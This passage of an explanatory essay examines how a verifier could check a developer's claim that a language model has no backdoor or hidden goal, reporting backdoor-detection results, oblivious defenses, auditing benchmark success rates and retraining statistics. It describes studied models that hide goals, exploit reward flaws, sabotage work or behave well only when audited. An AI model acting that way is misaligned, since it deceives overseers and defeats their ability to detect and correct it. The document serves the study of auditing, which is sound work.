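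Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85 to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither side's models beat chance. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger. A verifier with a perfect record would have the attacker's examples but might not know which of 15.6 billion documents they were.

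Sometimes she can remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without checking for germs. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

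$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

This takes three calculations, each with about a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer will almost certainly be right. An attacker who corrupted one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

The researchers prove similar results for machine learning, but only where the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as lying close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The proofs assume nothing about how the suspect model was built, so in these cases the verifier can confirm that the cleaned-up system is safe from the backdoor without any training record. Good answers to open-ended questions have no known structure of this kind, so the method does not yet work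 for the invented developer's language model.

### How often auditors find hidden goals

The verifier cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal, but she can look for one. Researchers measure how well such searches work by training a model to have a secret goal or habit and asking auditors to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an early test from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents performed on the same task.

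| Models | Auditors | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The model from the 2025 test | Human teams | 3 of 4 |
| The same model | One AI agent | 13% |
| The same model | Many AI agents that pooled their findings | 42% |
| All 56 *AuditBench* models | AI agent that could only chat with the model | 35.5% |
| All 56 *AuditBench* models | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| The hardest 14 *AuditBench* models | AI agent, average over all sets of tools | 22.2% |
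| Anthropic's three saboteurs and two harmless models | Human with an AI agent | All five identified correctly |
| Anthropic's three saboteurs | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 |

Some of these rates make auditing look more reliable than it is. The *AuditBench* agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. Anthropic's saboteur models had no training in hiding their sabotage, and the AI agent still missed two of them. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious conversations.

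If an audit finds a hidden goal, it refutes the developer's claim. A clean result only makes the claim more likely. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden goal, and her audit finds 58% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%$$

If the audit detects only 22% of hidden goals and finds none, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 8%. If the model recognises audits and behaves well during them, the chance stays at 10%.

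Nobody knows the detection rate for goals that arise by accident in a frontier model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of ways to explain models' behaviour, says it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours also help with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think implanted behaviours may be easier to find. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no test model yet reliably evades audits by planning to do so. The published success rates therefore don't cover models that can do this, which would worry a verifier most.

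Prasanna and colleagues propose training a weaker model, the student, on the answers of a model that may be hiding a goal. They hope the student picks up the goal but not the ability to hide it. In their experiments, an AI auditor that read three answers from a student identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the original models. Most of the improvement disappeared when the student and the original were built from different pre-trained models. Finding a hidden goal in the student is evidence that the original has it, but finding none doesn't rule it out, because the student may have failed to learn the goal.

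The verifier could also examine the model's internal calculations instead of relying on its answers. In one *AuditBench* case, an agent using a tool that breaks these calculations into recognisable topics found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. On average, however, such tools raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, and lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

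If researchers could read all of a model's goals from its weights, the verifier could confirm the claim about hidden goals without knowing how the developer trained the model. Current tools are far from that. For the networks covered by the 2022 theorem, no efficient tool of this kind could find the backdoor unless one of the theorem's assumptions about hard problems is wrong.

### Training the model again

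A verifier with unlimited money could repeat the developer's procedure many times and audit each new model. She would have to use a different seed each time, because an exact repeat would produce the same weights. If an audit always caught a hidden goal and she found none in n independent models, she could be 95% confident that the procedure produces such goals at a rate of no more than

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

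For 20 models, the limit is about 14%. To bring it below 5%, she would need 59 models, which would take the developer's cluster 11 years. With an audit that finds only 58% of hidden goals, the limit for 20 models would rise to about 24%.

These repeats provide evidence about the procedure, but the released model could still be one of the rare failures. Its developer might also have tampered with the random numbers in that run alone, and repeats with untampered random numbers would not reveal this. The verifier could avoid this problem by insisting that the developer release one of the verifier's repeats instead. But if the procedure usually produces a goal that the audit cannot detect, all the repeats could have that goal and still pass the audit.

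The repeats could do more to refute the developer's claim. If 8 of 20 produced a model with a hidden goal, the released model might still be free of one, but the developer could no longer cite its training procedure as evidence of safety.

### What penalties can and cannot change

Penalties for false statements make it more likely that the developer believes what it says. They could work fairly well for a claim like "nobody knew of the flaw", because an old e-mail or a former employee might later disprove it. They are less useful for claims about motives, which are hard to disprove.

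Penalties of this kind add very little to claims about hidden goals, because the developer may not know whether the model has any. A law that made the developer liable for any harm the model caused, regardless of what the developer knew, would give it a reason to search harder before release. The verifier could then rely on better audits, but she still could not be certain whether this particular model had hidden goals.
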